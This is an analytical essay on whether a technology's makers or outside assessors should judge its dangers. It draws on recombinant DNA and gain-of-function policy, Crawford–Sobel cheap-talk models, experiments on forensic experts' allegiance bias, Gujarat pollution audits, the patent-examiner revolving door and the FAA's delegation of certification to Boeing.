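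Each part of the case for makers has some support here. The biologists raised the alarm before any accident, and even before doing the experiments that worried them. Berg acknowledged that the pause might cost them worthwhile research. The safer hosts were a design improvement that required a practitioner's knowledge. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss produced a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* with so many defects that it could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

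But the people at Asilomar had less expertise in the dangers. About 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a few journalists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The agenda left out both biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". In those years the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret programme to develop biological weapons, partly through genetic engineering. A weapons specialist might have thought deliberate misuse at least as worrying as an accident. Sundaram also raises the possibility that the scientists were trying to head off stricter regulation from outside.

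Outsiders soon judged the same research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, sought a halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to examine them. None of the members was a molecular biologist. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead with a few more precautions than the federal government required. It showed that lay people could reach a reasonable verdict on a hazard, but it had the advantage that scientists had already described the hazard.

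### From funder's review to an independent board

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research on recombinant DNA, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Critics objected less to the agency both funding and regulating the research as the years passed without an accident and the NIH relaxed its rules.

The dispute arose again over research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In 2011 the public learned that two NIH-funded teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers voluntarily paused such work in 2012, and in 2014 the government stopped funding some of it. Funding resumed at the end of 2017 under a new review by the health department, which includes the NIH. The funding agency chose which proposals to send for review, and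 the reviewers saw only a handful.

Sundaram notes that concerns about the safety and security of pathogen research have usually come from outside the field, from specialists in biosecurity or epidemiology. This counts against expecting insiders to raise the alarm. But these specialists knew enough biology to follow the experiments, and they had spent more time than most virologists thinking about how epidemics start.

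The covid pandemic made the dispute more heated, because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to pause or review funding for research of this kind. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work that may help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. An independent board is to take over the funders' review of projects that might fall under the ban.

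The board's independence has limits. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the funding agencies will set it up and receive its recommendation. The policy moves the assessment away from the funders but leaves the decision with them. Researchers must also keep checking whether their own work falls under the rules, so they will still be the first to assess it, and they may be the only people who know what an experiment could produce.

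Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter rules, warns that this policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. About 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the critics are right that many of these projects pose little danger, the suspensions show that an assessor's poor understanding can do harm even without a laboratory accident.

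Others want a board with more power. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues that final approval of risky grants should move from the NIH to a commission "free of any government agency biases or private financial interests". It supports the Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill that would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. But Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) showed no further progress between September 2025 and June 2026. The executive branch's advisory board was due to begin work under the new policy in mid-November 2026.

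Heritage also wants leading scientists on its commission. Many leading American virologists depend on NIH grants, so a strict rule against ties to the agency would exclude much of the available expertise. A loose rule would bring back the conflict of interest the commission is meant to remove.

### Technical skill and foresight

One objection to relying on a technology's makers is that they may have little idea what it will do to the world. The forum post *Against Conflating Expertise* compares AI developers with a master mechanic of printing presses in Gutenberg's time, who would have been no better than anyone else at predicting the effects of printing. It recommends listening instead to people who know history, economics, law and game theory. When a commenter asked for other cases in which outsiders had predicted an invention's effects better than its inventors, the author offered the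 internet and nuclear weapons, arguing that game theory prepares people better than physics does to think about nuclear war.

The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. In June 1945, before the atomic bomb had been used on any city, a group of scientists on the American atomic project, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would probably start an arms race. A year later Bernard Brodie, a military strategist who had no part in building the bomb, explained how countries might survive such a race through deterrence, in which the main purpose of armed forces would be to prevent wars. He could work this out only after the government had revealed what the bomb could do.

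Franck's group also had no power to act on its warning. Sundaram distinguishes being "an authority" on a subject from being "in authority" over it, and Franck's group was only the first. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research could carry out their own decision because they controlled the experiments, but engineers in a company or a weapons programme often cannot carry out theirs.

The printing-press objection is strongest for slow effects on society, such as changes in work or politics, where knowing how the machine works explains little of what happens. It is weaker for a sudden catastrophe. Whether an altered virus will spread between people, for example, depends mainly on biology, and studying history cannot answer it. The objection also applies to makers who know only their technology, so defenders of dual expertise can accept the point about the mechanic and ask for experts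 who have studied the dangers as well.

Even such experts may define the danger too narrowly. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, argued in reply to Collins and Evans that the main question in many public controversies is which knowledge counts as relevant. In Downer's example from aviation, the FAA treats a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. This makes it harder to argue for smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, even though the impact is survivable in about 80 per cent of US airline accidents. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha also argue, in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), against letting biologists frame the debate on gene editing, with recombinant DNA as the precedent. Sarewitz (2015), in *CRISPR*, goes further and calls the weighing of benefits and risks a political task rather than an academic one.

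Supporters of expert judgement can concede much of this. Other people could decide which dangers the experts must examine and how much risk is acceptable, while the experts estimate how likely each danger is. That division would have put biological warfare on the agenda at Asilomar and still left scientists to judge how bacteria behave. People disagree less about whether extinction would be bad, but they can still disagree widely about which routes to it deserve attention, and experts are likely to notice the ones closest to their own work.

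The shortage of people with both kinds of knowledge is a harder objection to answer. Downer reports that between 1980 and 1992, the number of company engineers acting for the FAA rose from about three to 11 for each member of its certification staff. In some areas with the most complex systems, there were more than 30 for each staff member. The agency relied most on manufacturers where the technology was newest, which is also where independent knowledge would have been most useful.

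Sundaram proposes training more people by teaching science students about existential risk in compulsory courses suited to their field. More practising scientists could also take part in meetings on the treaty that bans biological weapons. In time, this could give both laboratories and regulators better assessors. But Sundaram points out that doctoral students depend on the head of their laboratory for money, materials and a career. A student trained to recognise a danger may still have to report it to someone who would prefer not to hear about it.

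## Weighing a maker's bias against an outsider's ignorance

An insider is probably a better judge than an outsider who knows nothing if the insider's bias is slight, and a worse one if it is severe. Economists have a standard model for finding how much bias is too much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) uses it to work out how much an expert will reveal to a decider who wants something slightly different. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) examines when the decider would do better to let the expert decide. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000), a study of how to regulate financial advisers, derives exact solutions for the simplest version of the model.

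### What a biased expert will reveal

Suppose the right level of restriction on a new technology is a number *x* between 0 (no restriction) and 1 (a complete ban). Before anyone investigates, every level is equally likely to be right. The maker knows *x* but would prefer *x* − *b*, which is too lax by a fixed amount *b*. The loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

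If the maker decides, the choice is always off by *b*, so the loss is *b*². A decider who knows nothing does best to choose 0.5. Their average loss is then the average of (0.5 − *x*)² over all values of *x*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A decider who knows nothing can also ask the maker, but can't correct the maker's report just by adding *b*. A maker who expected that correction would understate by 2*b*, the decider would learn to add 2*b*, and so on until nobody could believe a precise report. Crawford and Sobel showed that the maker ends up dividing the range into intervals and revealing only which interval contains *x*. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in part of the original proof, but the theorem stands.

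The lengths of the intervals follow from the maker's incentives. The decider responds to each report by choosing the midpoint of the interval. If *x* lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the maker must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other, so the maker's preferred level, *x* − *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one above it. *N* intervals fit into the range only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. Within an interval of length *L* the average squared error is *L*²/12, and *x* falls in that interval with probability *L*. Adding up *L*³/12 over all the intervals gives a total loss of

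1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

Vaguer reports are also possible, so this formula takes the largest *N* that fits, which is the best case for the decider.

With *b* = 0.1, two intervals fit and the boundary is at 0.7. The maker can credibly report whether *x* is above or below 0.7. The decider chooses 0.85 if told it is above and 0.35 if told it is below. The warning is more precise than the reassurance because it goes against the maker's interest. With *b* = 0.3, only one interval fits, so the report contains no information.

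| Who decides | Loss if *b* = 0.1 | Loss if *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| A decider who knows nothing | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| A decider who hears the maker's report | 0.031 | 0.083 |

At the smaller bias, letting the maker decide is three times better than listening to the maker and deciding for oneself. Ottaviani proves that in this model the maker's own decision is better whenever the report carries any information at all. The maker's decision has a small, steady error but uses everything they know, much of which they will not share with someone else who is deciding. The advantage is proportionally larger for very small biases, where the loss from relying on reports is roughly *b*/3. With *b* = 0.01, that loss is about 0.0033, against 0.0001 if the maker decides.

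The maker's reports become worthless once *b* reaches 0.25, but the maker remains the better decider until *b* reaches about 0.289, where *b*² equals 1/12. So a government may be right to leave a decision to a maker whose advice it could not believe. Dessein similarly found, under more general assumptions, that handing over a decision is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the party handing it over. A government should therefore tolerate more bias in the maker when it knows less itself.

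This apparently strong argument for letting makers judge their own technology rests on a comparison of only extreme arrangements. A government could instead set a legal minimum and let the maker choose freely above it. The best minimum in this model is *b* itself, which reduces the loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3. With *b* = 0.3, the loss is 0.054, clearly lower than under either the maker's free choice or an ignorant decider's guess. The minimum matters most when *x* is low, because the maker would otherwise choose almost no restriction. But the government can set it correctly only if it knows the size of the maker's bias, which researchers have measured in only a few settings.

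Regulators often have a different power, a veto over what a maker proposes. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves its holder worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A maker who expects a veto has a reason to shape the proposal to avoid one, so the proposal reflects less of what the maker knows. Sometimes it is best to delegate to an intermediary whose preferences lie between those of the two sides.

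Many decisions about technology are yes-or-no choices. The maker's report then amounts to a recommendation, which a decider with no other information can only follow or ignore. Following it has the same result as letting the maker decide, so delegation loses its advantage.

### An outsider who knows something

An outside assessor usually knows something about the technology. Suppose the assessor is unbiased but makes errors with variance *s*². If the assessor's estimate becomes the decision, the loss is *s*², so when *s*² is below *b*², it is better to let the assessor decide than the maker. With *b* = 0.1, the assessor's typical error has to be under 0.1, about a third of the typical error of someone who knows nothing. With *b* = 0.3, any knowledge is enough.

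Makers make honest mistakes too. Ottaviani finds that the losses from bias and from imperfect knowledge add up. If the maker's errors have variance *m*², the outsider is the better judge when *s*² is below *b*² + *m*². For a catastrophe that nobody has seen, a maker may understand the machine far better than an outsider does and still be almost as unsure whether it could cause one. When *m*² and *s*² are both large and nearly equal, even a small bias makes the outsider the better judge.

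A government can consult both the maker and an outside assessor, but the combined benefit may be smaller than the sum of the two. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies a leader who can consult one or two advisers and finds a trade-off between the adviser with closer views and the one with better information. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert may report more vaguely to a decision-maker who has some independent information. Hiring an outside assessor could therefore make the maker less forthcoming, and the government would have to subtract that loss from what the assessor contributes.

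The model also assumes that the maker already knows *x*, but in practice someone has to pay for the tests. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, finds that an adviser who must pay for information passes on all of it, since there is no point in buying facts to hide them. The adviser's bias then affects which facts the adviser looks for. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who can learn which action is best for the expert and which is best for the decider. An expert with the power to decide learns only about the expert's own best action, while one who has to persuade somebody else may learn what is useful to both. In those cases, asking for advice works better than delegating. This reverses the result in the table and is a good reason to make a company convince a regulator, even if the company knows more.

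Real advisers may also be more open than the model predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than they should if they cared only about their own payoff. The researchers put eight language models in the expert's role and told each one the true value and its bias. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative report in theory scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information). The seven models that reliably followed the format averaged 0.82. Their messages were mostly the true value plus the bias, so anyone who knew this habit could subtract the bias. The researchers could learn the habit by comparing hundreds of messages with the truth, but a government assessing an unprecedented danger has no such record for a maker's warnings.

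Some officials may also take a maker's report literally. If half of them do, the other half allow for the maker's bias, and the maker cannot tell which is which, then in Ottaviani's version of the game the maker shifts the report by 2*b*. The sceptical officials can work out the truth, but the credulous ones lose 4*b*², or 0.04 when *b* is 0.1, which is more than they would have lost by letting the maker decide.

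Squared error is a questionable measure of loss for catastrophes. Suppose disaster follows whenever the restriction is more than 0.15 too lax. A maker with a bias of 0.1 is always 0.1 too lax and never causes a disaster. An outsider whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08 has a lower squared error, 0.0064 against 0.010, but causes a disaster about 3 per cent of the time. A maker with a bias of 0.2, however, would cause one every time. The outsider can add a safety margin, but would then restrict most technologies more than necessary.

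### Spotting a danger and reporting it

In the model, a biased maker shades every judgement by the same amount. But people can also keep quiet about a danger altogether, and an invented example shows how much this might matter. Suppose a maker spots 95 per cent of a technology's dangers but reports only half of those, so the public hears of 47.5 per cent. An outsider who spots just 60 per cent but reports them all gives the public more warnings. The maker would have to report about 63 per cent of what they spot to match the outsider.

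If the outsider's misses are independent of the maker's silence, both fail to report a danger 0.525 × 0.4 = 21 per cent of the time, so together they catch 79 per cent. Of the 31.5 percentage points that the outsider adds, 28.5 are dangers the maker had spotted and kept quiet about, and only 3 are dangers the maker had missed. A fully candid maker would catch 95 per cent alone, so in this example making employees free to speak would help more than a second opinion.

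An outsider who sees only what the maker discloses cannot find anything the maker has hidden, so together they catch no more than 47.5 per cent of the dangers, however skilled the outsider is. If the outsider has independent access, together they catch at least 60 per cent, even if both tend to miss the same dangers. Access to a company's systems can therefore matter more than the assessor's qualifications.

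The example ignores false alarms, so an assessor who called every project dangerous would score 100 per cent. Suppose 10 projects in 1,000 are dangerous and the outsider also flags a tenth of the safe ones. The outsider will then flag 6 dangerous projects and 99 safe ones, so fewer than 6 per cent of the flagged projects are dangerous. A rule that stops a project whenever either assessor objects would catch more dangers but also stop more safe projects.

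Whether a 6 per cent chance of danger justifies stopping a project depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to stop a safe project. If it is 10 times as bad, the decider should stop a project only when the chance of danger is above about 9 per cent, so these projects should go ahead. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent, and the decider should stop them all. The example also treats all dangers alike. Makers might be most candid about the worst dangers because they would suffer too, or least candid because disclosing those dangers would end the project.

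### Who has a reason to look

That example used fixed detection rates, but how hard people look depends on what they gain from finding something. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why a decider might prefer two partisan investigators to one neutral one, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*. The argument can be applied to a government that can widen the use of a technology, restrict it or leave the rules alone. Evidence of benefits favours widening, and evidence of harm favours restriction. If investigators find both or neither, the rules stay as they are. A court could not verify how hard anyone searched or how good the evidence was, so the government can tie pay only to the decision.

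A single investigator then has a reason to stop halfway. Someone who earns a bonus when the rules change, and has already found evidence of benefits, would lose the bonus by also finding evidence of harm, because the rules would stay as they are. Suppose that each search costs 1 and has a 40 per cent chance of success. To get one person to search for both benefits and harm, the government has to offer a bonus of 12.5, and it will pay 6 on average for work that costs 2. If it uses two people and pays each a bonus only when the rules change in their direction, a bonus of about 4.2 is enough, and it will pay the two of them a total of 2 on average. If each search is at least 50 per cent likely to succeed, no bonus of this kind will persuade one person to do both searches.

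This argument gives an economic reason for Kantrowitz's rule that advocates should not be judges. It also gives a reason to doubt that a company's safety team will search hard for evidence on both sides if its rewards depend on the product's release. The argument assumes that investigators care only about pay and cannot hide or forge evidence. It also assumes that the critic is as likely to find evidence as the promoter, which is doubtful when the promoter controls the laboratory. Beniers and colleagues add that letting one side search first and the other respond can be cheaper, although decisions then take longer. Drug approval roughly follows this order, with the company presenting its case before the regulator looks for weaknesses.

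Regulators can have improper motives too. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) studies officials who might make corrupt deals with the firm they oversee. It shows that dividing the work among several regulators can protect against capture even if none of them is especially public-spirited. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) explains that corrupt bargains are harder to strike because each regulator has different information about the firm and does not know what the others have found. This protection depends on the regulators keeping their information from one another.

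That secrecy is a problem when a danger can be recognized only by combining what each regulator knows. One regulator may know that a microbe spreads easily and another that it resists treatment, but neither knows enough to be alarmed. Laffont and Martimort's argument is about separating regulators from each other, so it does not settle whether each agency's staff should have experience making the technology.

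Hiriart and colleagues instead divide the work by time, with one body inspecting a firm before any accident and another investigating afterwards. An inspector who takes a bribe then has to worry that the investigator will uncover both the negligence and the bribe, which helps even if the investigator is corruptible too. They cite Canada, whose transport department set aviation safety rules, ran airports and investigated crashes until the government created a separate safety board. Nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, so for the worst risks the second body would have to examine near misses or recheck the inspector's work while the technology is still being developed.

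The remaining question is whether firms or regulators should pay to look for harm. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers. The regulator cares about consumers, can act only once the product is on the market, and cannot fine the firm more than its profit. Any harm either one finds becomes public. It makes sense for the firm to investigate when learning about the harm would be expensive for the regulator and diverting resources from development would only slightly reduce the chance of a successful product. New and complicated technologies often meet the first condition.

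A regulator who acts efficiently after release removes the firm's reason to investigate the harm. Suppose a product would bring consumers benefits worth 20 and the firm a profit of 10. If nobody knows the true harm and the expected harm is well below 20, the regulator will allow the product, so an investigation can bring the firm only a fine or a ban. If the expected harm is 40, the regulator will ban the product unless someone shows that the harm is lower. The firm could avoid the ban by proving that the true harm is only 15, but it would gain nothing, because the fine has to take its whole profit of 10 to give the regulator a strong enough reason to investigate.

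A flat fine of 4 would let the firm keep 6 and give it a reason to investigate. But the regulator would count only the consumers' 20 and the fine of 4, so it would ban any product whose harm was above 24, even though products with harm up to 30 do more good than harm overall. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that no set of rules in their model can make both the firm and the regulator act efficiently when the firm ought to investigate. For technologies that regulators find hard to understand, the researchers suggest banning products whose harm is still unknown after a limited investigation, and being lenient with firms that reveal what they have found.

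Their suggestion works only if firms cannot hide bad results. They expect that if firms could choose what to disclose, regulators would become more suspicious, which could make firms either more or less willing to look for problems. A regulator who has to wait for the product to reach the market may also act too late, since a model like Mythos might do damage inside the company first.

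## How far incentives change expert judgement

Economists can work out how much bias a government should tolerate in an expert, but someone still has to measure how much bias experts have. The choice between insiders and outsiders depends less on bribery than on how much a stake in the outcome changes the judgement of competent people who mean to be honest. Court experts are a good group to test, because their ethical codes require impartiality but one side usually hires them.

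### The same files for two employers

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists under false pretences. The experts attended free training in two instruments for judging how dangerous an offender is, then returned about three weeks later to score sex offenders' files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at more paid work to come, according to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. The researchers assigned the experts to the two sides at random and had them all score the same offenders.

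One of the instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgement. The "prosecution" experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on it than the "defence" experts did. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 per cent. The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which has tighter scoring rules.

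The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defence group about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. Some experts showed no bias, but experience, speciality and attitude to sex offenders did not predict who would be biased.

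The experts were poor judges of their own bias. In follow-up surveys they all agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were fairly free of it. Older experts blamed younger ones, and those in the public sector blamed those in private practice. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators suggest willpower and introspection as remedies. These seem unlikely to work well, because people rarely notice this bias in themselves.

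Both groups earned the same fee, so the fee alone cannot explain the gap. The lawyer's talk, a sense of being on a team and the hint of future work could each have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate them. It also had no group working for a neutral employer, so we can't tell which side was further from the truth. Still, the experts had spent only 15 minutes with their supposed employer. A maker's staff have salaries, friends and years of work at stake, and I would be surprised if they favoured their employer less.

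### Later experiments and attempted cures

Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Sauerland and colleagues found it in three experiments in 2020, in which students assessed an alleged case of child sexual abuse after reading a letter from the defence or the prosecution. *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (Arbiyah and colleagues, 2023) reports no effect among 205 students in Belgium and the Netherlands who were given the same case and similar letters. The students worked online, and nearly half of those who started dropped out. Courts in both countries also rely less on a contest between two sides, which may have made the students less inclined to take a side.

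In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Participants rated the credibility of an allegation from 0 to 100. Those working for the defence gave an average of about 20, against 27 for those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The two opposing sides also differed in which evidence they stressed, and this difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). Because both results are so close to the usual threshold of 0.05, they are better read as similarly weak evidence of bias.

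Half of the German participants also used a method from intelligence work, checking each piece of evidence against every competing explanation, but it made no significant difference. Sauerland's team had also failed to reduce the bias by asking people to look for evidence on both sides. These later experiments make the size of the effect found by Murrie and colleagues less certain, but they do not overturn the finding, because none of them used practising experts who believed the job was real.

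Even the largest gap in that experiment would justify giving up only a little knowledge to avoid bias, because in the formal model an insider's squared bias is added to the squared random error. If the two sides were equally biased in opposite directions, each would be off by 0.425 times the random error. An outsider would then do at least as well as an insider only if the outsider's typical error was at most 9 per cent larger than the insider's random error. If one side was right on average and the other accounted for the whole gap, that limit would be 31 per cent.

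Bias matters more when a government averages several opinions, because averaging tends to cancel independent errors but does not remove a shared bias. A panel of ten outsiders would be more accurate than ten insiders who share a bias of 0.425, even if the outsiders' independent errors were about two-thirds larger. A large panel drawn from one company is therefore less reliable than its size suggests.

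### Choosing a friendly assessor

In real trials the gap between opposing experts can be wider. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes an earlier study of court cases in which prosecution experts gave offenders an average of about 24 points on the psychopathy checklist, and defence experts gave the same offenders about 18. That gap is twice the one in the experiment, where experts were assigned to sides at random. Some of the difference may come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts, or from experts picking sides, but the two studies also involved different offenders.

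Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, examined whether forensic psychologists would accept death penalty cases. Of 206 in places with the death penalty, 68 per cent would take these cases from anyone and 20 per cent would take none. Another 9 per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Those who refused all death penalty cases supported the death penalty less, on average, than those who would accept them from anyone.

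Most of the psychologists in the survey said they would work for either side, so there was fairly weak self-selection of the kind that could fill a laboratory with optimists. The survey also measured only what they said they would do, and an expert with strong views may still score a file without bias.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors had probably not taken them. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent technicians to repeat the readings. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particulate air pollution,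 but the technicians found 59 per cent. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system in which the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. The fee averaged 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly double what other plants paid and enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

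False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so the result did not depend on finding more honest firms.

The plants also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Capping a few extreme readings lowers that average to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Honest assessors made a difference mainly where the regulator was likely to act. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants only slightly over the limit, so those plants had little reason to spend money on getting under it.

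Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the study had no randomised comparison for them. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

The trial depended on a second person being able to measure the same chimney a week or two later. Nobody can recheck an estimate that a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. An outsider could still repeat some of a company's tests, or confirm that the company ran them. This would catch false data, even if it didn't settle how to interpret the results.

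### Sponsored research

A sponsor can influence the evidence without anyone falsifying a measurement. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, examined comparisons between industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices and studies with other funding. Industry-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results on whether a product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 37 per cent). If half of independent studies were favourable, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would be.

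Standard checks on study quality did not explain the difference. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions that sponsors can affect the outcome through how they frame the question and design the study. A company might, for instance, compare its drug with a weak rival in a trial that researchers then carry out impeccably. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, although only six papers had examined this.

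These comparisons use existing studies, whose funding was not randomly assigned. Companies may prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results even without bias. WONCA's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* adds that 19 of the 75 papers in the review looked at the size of a treatment's benefit, but these papers differed too much to combine. The review therefore gives no overall figure for how much sponsorship inflates a drug's apparent benefit. A regulator that relies on a maker's studies should have a say in which questions the maker tests, as well as check the answers.

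### The next job

Patent examiners in the United States are government employees, separate from the inventors and the law firms that file most applications. But many examiners leave after a few years to join those law firms. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney can earn $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who judged them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers.

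The office distributes applications almost at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to find a job. This suggests that the leniency did not arise only because firms hired people who happened to approve of their work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

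None of this requires a corrupt deal, since an examiner may only want to avoid annoying a possible employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against concluding that governments should ban such moves. A ban could discourage able people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

Evidence from other fields is less worrying. Earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture, and law firms that defend companies against the US financial regulator tend to hire its tougher lawyers. Credit-rating analysts, though, give slightly higher ratings to companies they later join, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that companies appoint more former regulators when the rules for those companies become stricter. The companies may be buying influence, or they may need people who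 understand the new rules. The prospect of such a job gives officials a reason to learn their work well or to be lenient, depending on which they expect employers to reward.

### Matching the remedy to the bias

| Source of bias | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate distortion | Surprise rechecks, with penalties or pay tied to accuracy | Someone must be able to establish the right answer |
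| Unconscious leaning | Hiding the employer's identity from the assessor, and stricter scoring rules | An assessor who needs access to a new technology usually knows who made it |
| Selection of friendly assessors | Having someone other than the maker choose, preferably at random | There must be enough qualified people to choose from |
| Hope of a future job or contract | Better public careers, review of decisions by a second person, or a waiting period before changing sides | Long waiting periods may put off the best candidates |

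Penalties would do little to reduce unconscious bias, because people who believe they are being fair see no reason to change. Appointing an opposing expert may help, but it adds a second bias. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on legal procedure, argues that people who take on an adversarial role come to interpret evidence and form beliefs in ways that suit the role. A critic whose job is to find dangers may therefore sincerely overestimate them, and whoever makes the decision has to allow for that too.

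No study here directly compares changing who pays with changing who judges. In Gujarat, private auditors became far more accurate once the plants stopped choosing and paying them and somebody checked their work. That is a good reason to try changing an expert's incentives before replacing the expert with someone who knows less. But the patent office pays its examiners from public funds and assigns their cases almost at random, and some of them still favoured firms they might later join. These measures stop firms from choosing or paying their assessors, but they don't remove an assessor's incentive to please a future employer.

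Random assignment also needs enough assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they offered to do more audits than the researchers needed. With a new technology, most of the few qualified people may work for the companies that make it. They would be in a similar position to Boeing engineers who check Boeing aircraft on the regulator's behalf but depend on Boeing for their salaries and careers.

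## When the same people build and certify

For decades Boeing's engineers checked Boeing's aircraft on the US government's behalf, and the safety record looked excellent. US airlines made more than 10 million flights a year between 2010 and 2018, and only one passenger died in an accident in that whole period. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme also develops a dangerous machine and judges its safety. It has run ships' reactors since the 1950s and has a reputation for making very few mistakes. The dual role alone therefore can't explain why Boeing's arrangement became a scandal while the Navy's is seen as a model.

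### How the FAA delegates its work

An American manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft complies with the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Certification plans set out how the company will show this. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. For a delegated finding, an authorised employee of the manufacturer examines the tests and calculations and declares, on the FAA's behalf, that the design complies. The FAA is then supposed to review this work, focusing on the riskiest parts, before it issues a type certificate approving the design.

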